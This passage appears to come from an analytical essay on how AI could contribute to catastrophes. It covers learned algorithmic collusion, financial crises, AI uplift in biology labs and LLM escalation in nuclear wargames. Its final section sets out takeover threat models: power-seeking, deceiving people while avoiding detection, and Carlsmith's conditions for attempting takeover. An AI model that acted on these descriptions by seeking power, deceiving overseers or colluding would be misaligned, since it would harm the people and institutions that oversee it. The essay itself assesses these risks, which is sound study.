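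Calvano and colleagues measured the algorithms' profits on a scale where 0 percent is the profit under ordinary competition and 100 percent is the profit of a monopoly. Across a wide range of settings, the algorithms ended up between 70 and 90 percent. The figure was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three, and 56 percent with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The researchers therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, this response made the original price cut unprofitable. When the algorithms had no memory, and so could not respond to a cut, prices stayed close to the competitive level. The algorithms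 with memory had learned by trial and error to punish undercutting, although they were not designed to collude and could not communicate.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which several learning algorithms receive private information about an asset's value. They trade the asset alongside uninformed investors, while market makers adjust the price. Competing traders would normally trade aggressively on such information until the price reflected it. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively, which kept their profits above the competitive level.

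Dou and colleagues identify two ways that trading algorithms learn to trade timidly. In calm markets, they learn to treat an unusual price move as a sign that someone has traded too aggressively, and they retaliate by trading aggressively themselves, which discourages aggressive trading. In noisier markets, they all make the same learning error. When an aggressive trade loses money through bad luck, as sometimes happens, the algorithm stops trying it and so never discovers that the loss was a fluke. The second way requires even less of a world model than the first, because the shared error has the same effect as an agreement.

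Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* (2026) that Q-learning reaches these outcomes too slowly to matter to a real firm. In the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. The critics also point out that all the competitors have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though a different pricing rule would earn more. In their view, the firms would need an agreement to synchronise this closely. Similarly, when Calvano and colleagues gave trained algorithms new partners, the profit measure dropped from 85 to about 20 percent before it recovered.

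The strong objections to the claim that shops' pricing software is already forming cartels have less force in finance, where millions of rounds can pass in days or hours and firms often buy similar models and data from the same suppliers. Calvano and colleagues note the difference in speed but warn that their analysis doesn't apply to financial markets without changes. Neither experiment produced a crash, but both weaken the reassuring assumption that independent systems must understand one another before they can act together.

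### Why learned models are weakest in a crisis

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) applies a similar argument to financial stability. When a shock arrives, each bank must choose whether to keep lending and holding its assets or to run, which means selling assets and calling in loans. Running is the better choice if others are about to run, and the first to do so loses least. AI systems can work out the better choice much faster than committees of bankers. They may calm the market sooner than people would if staying is better, but if running is better they will all run, and a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to smooth out small disturbances and make the rare large ones worse.

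They also doubt that AI can learn much about crises in advance. They estimate that a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis about once every 43 years. At that rate, twenty years of one country's data have a 62 percent chance of containing no crisis at all. Pooling many countries gives more examples, but crises differ in their details, and regulators change the rules after each one to keep it from recurring in the same form. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a very capable agent may still have learned little about rare events. A trading model can be right on thousands of ordinary days even though its training data include almost no evidence about crises.

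A system with only a local model is less able to manipulate a crisis deliberately, but more likely to contribute to one by accident. Systems trained on data from the same calm years will probably underestimate the same risks and then detect them at the same time.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. The committee also raised the possibility that a model might learn that it profits from periods of market stress and then act to cause them. The model could do this without a theory of crises, because it would only need to find, from prices and its own profits, that certain trades are often followed by profitable turmoil.

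In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, listed correlated trading and dependence on a few suppliers among AI's main dangers. Its follow-up report in October 2025 found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring firms' use of AI and lacked good data. In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and other authorities for a "wait and see" approach and asked for stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock. These warnings are about what could happen, as no financial crisis so far has been shown to be caused by AI.

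### From a crash to a depression

A market crash can end in an afternoon, and it often happens without a depression, which means years of lost output and high unemployment. No recession followed the 1987 crash, although it was far larger than the flash crash. The US Federal Reserve announced the morning after the 1987 crash that it would supply banks with the cash they needed.

During the Great Depression, about 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and the Federal Reserve let the money supply shrink by roughly a third. Many economists think the Federal Reserve's response did more harm than the stock market crash of 1929. Nobody planned the Depression, and the officials had a poor model of what their own decisions would do. A society can therefore fall into a depression without a capable adversary if the people who could stop it misjudge the situation or act too late.

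Automation might leave officials less time to stop a financial crisis. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits, and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Officials had the weekend to decide what to do, and on 12 March the American government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits. The panic at other banks then eased. Danielsson and Uthemann think that a crisis among AI systems might not leave officials even a weekend, and they suggest that central banks set up lending that starts automatically and run AI systems of their own.

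Causing a depression on purpose is much harder than causing a crash, because an AI system, or a person using one, would have to keep the economy down while central banks and governments tried to revive it. A central bank can create its own currency without limit, so an attacker can't win by outspending it. The attacker would have to predict which banks a government will rescue, whether lenders will trust one another again and whether the public will believe a guarantee. Each of these reactions depends on the others, just as a general's obedience in the takeover case depends on what other people do. The attacker would also get poor feedback, since figures for output and employment arrive weeks or months late and statisticians later revise them.

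The easiest target for such an attacker would probably be public trust. A false rumour about one bank is easy to spread and requires little knowledge. An intrusion that corrupted account records might do more damage, because a central bank can replace lost money more easily than it can re-establish who owns it. Landymore (2026), in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, reports that Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, advised people in October 2026 to hold a few weeks' spending in cash in case AI-powered attacks disabled the financial system. This is sensible for one household, but if every household did it in the same week, the withdrawals would amount to a bank run. Starting such a panic takes far less foresight than keeping it going after the authorities respond.

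Societies have recovered from even the worst depressions on record, so a depression would be a severe but recoverable disaster unless it led to something else, such as a war.

### Stopping the spread

The five-second trading pause of 6 May 2010 worked by preventing each sale from pushing the price down and setting off the next, which did not require anyone at the exchange to know why the market was falling. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, which collected buyers' and sellers' orders and set a single price for them.

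A trading halt is much less effective if it covers only part of the market. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares that afternoon, but orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, found that Accenture shares traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. American regulators have since limited how far a share's price can move within a few minutes on any exchange. They also revised the rules that halt the whole stock market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent and again at 13 percent, except late in the day, and stops for the rest of the day at 20 percent. The 7 percent limit stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

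Trading halts can also cause the rush to sell that they are meant to prevent, because traders who expect a halt try to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading across the market after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On the rule's fourth day in force, the market reached both limits and closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

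Other safeguards act on a single firm. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to the program sending the orders. A simple automatic stop would have ended the episode in its first moments, even if no one understood Power Peg.

Pauses are harder to use on bank deposits, because people need their money to live. President Franklin Roosevelt nonetheless closed every American bank for about a week in March 1933. Depositors later returned much of the cash they had withdrawn, largely because they believed the government's assurance that the reopened banks were sound. The closure halted the run, but preventing it from resuming required a judgement about what the public would believe.

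### The demand profile

The ratings below cover three separate cases, which are a crash, a depression that nobody intends, and a depression that an attacker causes and sustains. The first two can happen even if no part of the system has a global model. The ratings exclude a slow loss of jobs and wages to AI, which is a different process.

| | Sudden market crash | Depression nobody intends | Depression caused and sustained on purpose |
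|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Prices and the system's own position | None beyond each firm's own business | Banks, central banks, governments and the public, and how they affect one another |
| Accuracy | Adequate on ordinary days, poor in the crash itself | Poor models make it more likely | Rough on most matters, high for rescues and public trust |
| Horizon | Seconds to minutes | None, since nobody is following a plan | Months to years |
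| Feedback | Instant, but distorted by other systems' trades | Late for the officials trying to stop it | Late, revised and partly hidden |
| Retries | Plentiful until losses or a halt end trading | Not needed | Few, because authorities change the rules after each attempt |
| Opposition | Automatic halts, and buyers looking for bargains | Central banks and governments, if they act in time | The same authorities, now also looking for an attacker |
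| Who supplies the knowledge | Nobody needs to, though a manipulator can | Nobody | The AI, or a human group with expert knowledge of finance |

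## Biological and nuclear scenarios, where trial and error is slow or impossible

A computer or a market usually responds to an action within seconds, but an experiment with living cells can take days or weeks, and nobody can rehearse a nuclear war. Neither biological nor nuclear scenarios fit neatly into the division between local and global models. Deliberately causing a disease outbreak requires a very accurate model of only a small part of the world. A nuclear war could begin because a computer system has a broad but inaccurate model of a foreign government.

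### Skills that are hard to write down

In the biological scenario that AI companies discuss most, a person uses AI to help make a dangerous pathogen. This requires only a local model, because the person mainly has to predict how living material will behave in one laboratory. Making the model accurate enough is harder, because a mistake early in a long procedure can ruin weeks of work and go unnoticed until the end.

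Laboratory feedback is slow, which limits retries, and a failed experiment often doesn't reveal which step went wrong. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of working, eight attempts give a 57 percent chance of at least one success. Those attempts take eight weeks in a lab that can make one a week, but eight seconds for a program that can make one a second.

Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. An experienced technician, for example, can tell by looking whether cells are healthy. In misuse scenarios, the human operator supplies part of the knowledge and the AI supplies the rest, but an AI that communicates mainly in text may not be able to provide tacit knowledge the operator lacks.

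### A trial with 153 novices

AI systems outperform experts on several written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that ability helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best language models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

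Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a non-dangerous virus chosen for the study. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they could try each task as often as time allowed. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

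The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold.

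Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. The tasks were much harder than expected, which left the trial too small to settle whether AI helped. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the share of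 people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

The models were least useful where one specific answer had to be right. In the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, so although participants with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner, they were no more likely to request the correct ones. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos probably conveyed some of the tacit knowledge that text could not.

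The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain anything or join the tasks into one continuous project. But it was also harder in that they had only four hours of training in using AI, could not ask an expert, and had to stop work when the session ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

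### Why the result may not hold for current models

The strongest models in the trial are now well over a year old, and newer ones may make fewer errors of knowledge, such as wrong sequences and poorly chosen materials. Better answers would not remove the practical difficulty. Suppose, hypothetically, that a beginner chooses the right approach 30 percent of the time and then carries it out correctly 20 percent of the time, for an overall success rate of 6 percent. An AI that always gave the right approach would more than triple that rate, to 20 percent, but four out of five beginners would still fail for lack of hands-on skill.

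Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could supply the rare expertise that Anthropic considers the main limit on developing new weapons.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

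Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card for the version released in November 2026, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2. Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work with the model on demanding research problems. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

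These results show that the model is much better at reading and analysis than at judging which plans would work. But they are based on written plans, so they can't be compared directly with novices' success rates in the lab. The participants were also experts, who can recognise a bad suggestion that a beginner might follow. Hong and colleagues' finding about beginners therefore gives little reassurance about a trained team that already has the practical skills.

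Mowshowitz agrees that the new model probably falls short of CB-2 but is not convinced that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the earlier judgement for relying on evaluations that are hard for outsiders to repeat because they need a lot of expert labour. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold has also changed from helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts to substituting for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old wording without meeting the new one.

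Anthropic's safeguards suggest that it does not rely on the threshold alone. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched its public Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, because a skilled attacker can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar division, with biology safeguards on the public model and a separate application for organisations that want the less restricted one. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Unlike the people in the trial, these users were trained scientists.

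### From an outbreak to extinction

A severe pandemic does not require a model of the whole world. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, and nobody designed it or planned its route. Someone who deliberately started an outbreak would need an accurate model of the biology but could know nothing about how societies work.

Extinction does, because an epidemic tends to stop before it has reached everyone. In the simplest textbook model, the share z of the population that eventually catches a disease satisfies

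z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

R is the average number of people each infected person infects at the start of an outbreak. If R is 3 and nobody changes their behaviour, 94 percent of people catch the disease. The remaining 6 percent, nearly 500 million people worldwide, escape because too few uninfected people are left for the disease to keep spreading. If people halve their contacts, R falls to 1.5 and only 58 percent catch it. Real populations are less evenly mixed than this model assumes, and some communities have very little contact with anyone else.

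Many people who catch a disease survive it. Even an event that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people. An agent that wanted extinction would have to kill those survivors too, and it might not be able to find some of them. The errors in its model that matter most are therefore those about unusual people and places.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. It does not consider whether an AI would try, and it counts only the complete loss of the species as extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained in Scientific American that the team of three had been sceptical of predictions of extinction.

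The researchers could not show that AI could cause extinction in any of the three scenarios, but they could not rule it out either. Vermeer says it would be very hard, though not completely out of reach. In the nuclear scenario, for example, the team judged that even a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet, would probably leave survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that an AI could still cause great devastation if it had that aim, enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

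RAND found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of causing it, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it were gone.

The last two requirements call for a much broader world model. To deceive people in many countries for years, an AI has to predict what they will notice and whom they will tell. To outlast its maintainers, it has to run power stations, repair machines and replace worn-out chips without human workers, which requires understanding much of the industrial economy. The AI could learn some of this by trial and error, but a failed attempt at killing people would alert the survivors.

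A system far more capable than the study's human analysts might find a route to extinction that they did not consider, but the third and fourth requirements would probably still apply to most deliberate routes, since people anywhere would resist and an AI would still need hardware. The study counted only extinction, so it provides little evidence about how likely a severe catastrophe short of extinction is.

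### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

A nuclear war can begin without anyone having an accurate plan for it. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite system for detecting missile launches. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very tense. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* recounts that Oko reported the launch of five missiles from the United States. Petrov judged the report false.

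Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because a real American attack would have used a barrage of missiles to cripple the country, not five. He also doubted the satellite technology. Ground-based radar, which he considered more reliable, would have detected incoming missiles a few minutes later, but it showed nothing unusual. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

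Oko used a local model that linked certain patterns of light to missile launches. The model presumably worked on most days and failed under rare conditions. Petrov had a coarse model of how the American government would start a war, and it was good enough for him to correct Oko's error.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such coarse knowledge can change the estimated chance of an attack. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000 and that the satellites give a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. An alarm is then ten times as likely to be false as real, so the chance of an attack is about 9 percent. Suppose also that only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, while false alarms typically show just a few. If the alarm shows five missiles, the chance of an attack falls to about 0.1 percent.

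Misplaced trust in the system has the opposite effect. An officer who believed that the satellites gave a false alarm on only 1 night in a million would think an attack 99 percent likely after an alarm. Considering the small number of missiles would lower that estimate only to 50 percent. The satellite data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a false belief about how often the system is wrong.

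It is hard to know how close the world came to war, because Petrov did not control any missiles and his superiors might have doubted the warning themselves. But someone who had only the warning system's report, or who had learned to trust it without question, could not have corrected it as he did.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An AI adviser could give leaders a more persuasive and far more detailed picture of an adversary than Oko did. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't rule out using AI for intelligence analysis and military advice, as armed forces already do. Researchers have tested how language models behave in crises by having them play the leaders of imaginary countries.

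*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first of these studies, and the models it used are now several generations old. In each simulation, one language model controlled eight imaginary nations, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could choose from 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack, and a separate language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting situations: calm, after an invasion and after a cyberattack.

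To measure escalation, the researchers gave each action a score that rose steeply with its severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and added up each nation's scores for the day. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant fall in score over the simulation. GPT-3.5's average score in the calm situation rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, scores jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict these jumps. The models also built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed.

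| Model | Nuclear actions as a share of all actions, calm start | Average nuclear actions per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 Base | 7.08% | 20.4 |

GPT-3.5's nations took hundreds of actions in each run, so a rate of 0.21 percent amounts to about one nuclear action per run on average. GPT-4 Base had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and nobody would deploy it in that form. Rivera and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. The results depend on how they worded the instructions, and their world had eight simplified nations and let every action take effect immediately.

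*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more recent models and looked directly at how well they predicted each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

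In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the other country's homeland. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to full-scale war. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

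These figures are not comparable with those of Rivera and colleagues, because Payne counts games, whereas they count individual actions. One nuclear action in a long game raises Payne's measure much more than theirs.

The models' forecasts were fairly good on average but failed at some of the most important moments. Payne scored actions on a scale that runs to 1,000 for full-scale nuclear war, with tactical nuclear use at 450. Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But when the models underestimated an opponent, they missed by 135 to 179 points on average.

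Deadlines caused some of the worst errors. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every time it faced another model. When the scenario set a deadline that would make a losing position final, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 usually threatened more than it did and predicted a non-nuclear offensive. GPT-5.2 instead chose a broad nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into full-scale war. Gemini's model of its opponent fitted the earlier turns well but did not account for how the deadline would change the opponent's incentives, much as a trading model trained in calm years can fail to predict a crisis.

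The rules of Payne's game make the escalation figures hard to interpret. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions. Nuclear attacks on conventional forces gained more, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Full-scale nuclear war ended the game in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. A model that escalated may therefore have understood the game correctly, though real leaders would also have to live in the country that the other side attacked.

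The study also included only 21 games, and no people played under the same rules for comparison. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Newer models may behave differently. The 95 percent figure is not an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons. The forecasting failures are more informative, because a wrong forecast of an opponent is wrong even if the rules reward escalation. They show that a model can describe its opponent perceptively and still mispredict the move that decides the outcome.

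### Catastrophes that accurate models enable and catastrophes that inaccurate models cause

A deliberate outbreak can happen only if somebody predicts the biology correctly, so a more accurate model makes one more likely. The same improvement should make a mistaken nuclear war less likely, because such a war happens when somebody believes a false prediction. Asking whether an AI understands the world well enough to be dangerous therefore assumes the biological scenario. In the nuclear scenario, the danger is that people act on what an AI tells them when it understands the world badly.

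The risk of the second kind therefore depends on people's trust as well as on the system's accuracy, and better accuracy can make people trust it too much. In a made-up example, a warning system gives ten false alarms in a decade and officers reject 99 percent of them, so they accept about one every hundred years. If engineers cut the false alarms to two in a decade, but officers come to trust the system more and reject only 90 percent, they will accept about one every fifty years, which makes the improved system twice as dangerous. The danger grows whenever the share of false alarms that officers accept rises by a larger factor than the number of false alarms falls.

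A second source of evidence helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Petrov could wait for ground radar because sunlight on clouds did not affect the radar. If the same AI model interpreted both the satellite images and the radar, one mistake could corrupt both reports, and they would seem to the officer to confirm each other. A safeguard against this kind of catastrophe is a person with an independent model of the adversary, enough time to use it and the authority to disagree.

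| | Deliberate outbreak | Deliberate extinction | Nuclear war through a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The biology and one laboratory | The biology or other threat, plus societies everywhere and the industry that keeps the AI running | None needed to cause it, a rough model of the adversary to prevent it |
| Accuracy | High | High even for unusual people and places | Low accuracy is the cause |
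| Horizon | Days or weeks between checks | Years | Minutes in a false alarm, days in a longer crisis |
| Feedback | Slow and often unclear | Slow and incomplete, since survivors may be hidden | May arrive only after the decision |
| Retries | Few, because each takes a long time | Very few, because survivors would be on guard | None after a launch |
| Opposition | Suppliers, AI companies and police beforehand, health services afterwards | Nearly everyone | The people who doubt the warning |
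| Who supplies the knowledge | Trained people, with AI filling gaps | The AI, with people it has persuaded or deceived | Nobody, since trust in a false report is enough |

The distinction applies to individual scenarios rather than whole fields. A laboratory could accidentally cause an outbreak by misjudging how dangerous its research was. Accurate predictions don't always calm a nuclear crisis. When Claude played itself in Payne's tournament, both sides had good reason to believe each other's threats, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh.

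A scenario can also combine an attacker's accurate model with other people's inaccurate one. An attacker that understood how a warning centre reached its conclusions could feed it false evidence of a missile attack, and the officers' mistaken beliefs could then lead to a nuclear launch. The attacker would not have to control any weapons, but it would have to predict what the officers would believe and whether any of them would doubt it, as Petrov did.

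## Deliberate takeover of governments and institutions

In a takeover, AI systems deliberately gain lasting control over human institutions. An AI system that set out to govern people against their will would have to deal with officers, ministers, judges and voters for years, including after they had realised what it was doing. An attacker feeding false evidence to a warning centre would only have to predict what a few officers would believe for a few minutes.

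Sienicki and Sienicki explain why a system might attempt a takeover without any hostility towards people. Extra resources and freedom of action help with many tasks, so a system could seek them as a means to some other goal. They add that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power.

### What a takeover has to achieve

To take over, an AI would need resources, people or institutions that act for it or depend on it, a way to stop organised resistance, and lasting control.

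Acquiring resources requires the narrowest model. An AI could learn to earn money or obtain computing power largely by trial and error, because markets and computers give quick feedback. Other people's reactions start to matter when the amounts are large enough for banks, suppliers or tax authorities to ask questions.

Gaining power through allies is harder, because the AI has to predict what each person wants, whom they will talk to, and what they will do if the arrangement stops suiting them. Gaining power through an institution's dependence on the AI may require no prediction. A ministry that has let an AI run its payroll will hesitate to switch the AI off, whether or not the AI foresaw this, and such dependence can grow without anyone planning it.

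To stop resistance, the AI has to predict who will resist and whether they will act together, because most governments can survive many separate protests more easily than one general strike.

Lasting control requires predicting furthest ahead. RAND found that an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to keep itself running without human workers. An AI that ruled people could have them do this work, but only while they obeyed, so it would have to anticipate changes in what they believe, fear and expect of one another.

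### When an AI would attempt it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts the conditions for a rational takeover attempt into three groups. The first concerns planning. The AI must be able to search for plans, choose between them and carry them out, and its behaviour must come from that planning. It must also stick to the plan it chooses, and its search must include plans for takeover.

That last condition requires some knowledge of the wider world, since the AI has to know that paths to power exist and what it could gain from them. An AI could have this knowledge and still never consider such a plan, just as a person going out for coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it.

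The second group concerns goals. The AI must care about what happens in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and then help it achieve its goals. For example, an AI that only wants coffee within five minutes has no reason to pursue a plan that takes a year.

The third group concerns incentives. Carlsmith treats the choice as roughly a matter of expected value, which makes it possible to write the condition as

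p > (B − F) / (S − F)

Here p is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, S is how much it values a successful takeover, F is how much it values the result of a failed one, and B is how much it values its best option that involves no takeover. If S is 100, F is 0 and B is 90, the AI will attempt a takeover only if p is above 90 percent. If B is 20, p only has to be above 20 percent. Carlsmith also allows for inhibitions, meaning things the AI dislikes doing along the way, which raise the threshold.

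An AI that is doing well without a takeover therefore needs to be almost certain of success. That certainty could come from overwhelming power or from very accurate predictions of how people will respond. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies on overwhelming power. It assumes an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways, so that at least one would suit its goals and get around its inhibitions. If takeover is difficult or possible in only a few ways, the AI's incentives are much less clear.

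Carlsmith assumes that the AI estimates its chances of taking over reasonably well, but an AI with a poor model of the world might not. If it underestimates its chances, it will not attempt a takeover even when it could succeed, and if it overestimates them, it will try and probably fail.

### The case that takeover requires a broad and accurate model

People who discover a takeover attempt will change their behaviour, so a model of how they behaved before may become inaccurate just when the AI needs it. They may also shut the AI down, so it cannot count on being able to try again after a bad prediction.

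It is particularly hard to predict whether people will resist together. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why with a model in which each person joins a riot once enough others have. The same model applies to an army under a usurper. Suppose that one of 100 officers will refuse orders whatever the others do, a second will refuse once one officer has, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 end up refusing. But if the second officer is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first refuses. A usurper who misjudged the second officer and was right about the other 99 could therefore expect one refusal and face 100.

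Predictions based on past behaviour can also be wrong. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* describes how American intelligence analysts, who had no recent photographs of Cuba, wrongly concluded in 1962 that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there. They reasoned that it had never done anything like that before. A takeover by AI would also be unprecedented, so neither the AI nor its opponents could learn much from earlier cases.

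In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman make a more general argument about long plans. They accept that AI may far surpass people at engineering, hacking and parts of science. But they think extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans, because events that involve many people become chaotic. Beyond some point, they argue, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

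More accurate information can bring quickly diminishing returns in political forecasting. Suppose, for example, that small errors in a forecast double every month. A forecaster who starts with information 1,000 times as accurate can then forecast only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

Barak and Edelman argue that long-range decisions reward intelligence less, citing test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above. Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. The scores are weak evidence about AI, because companies choose leaders for their contacts and temperament as well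 as their foresight, and differences between people may be a poor guide to a system that thinks very differently.

Barak and Edelman also expect long-range planners to be hard to train. If an AI learns only from the final result, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, fewer than 1 percent of 100-step attempts will reach a result worth learning from. When they wrote, this kind of training had succeeded mainly in games. AI systems have since completed long attacks on simulated networks, as in AISI's tests, but they got quick feedback throughout, which an AI carrying out a plan to govern a country would not get.

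Barak and Edelman's most important claim is that people facing an AI with long-term plans would have the help of AI tools for short tasks, such as securing computers, checking claims and simulating the effects of decisions. They compare two companies, one run by a person with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the company run entirely by AI would have a decisive advantage, because its AI chief executive would excel mainly at long-term planning, which chaos makes least useful.

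Princeton's Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that some tasks have a high irreducible error because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. According to *Prospect*, they also expect AI to stay bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions, which a usurper would most need to foresee.

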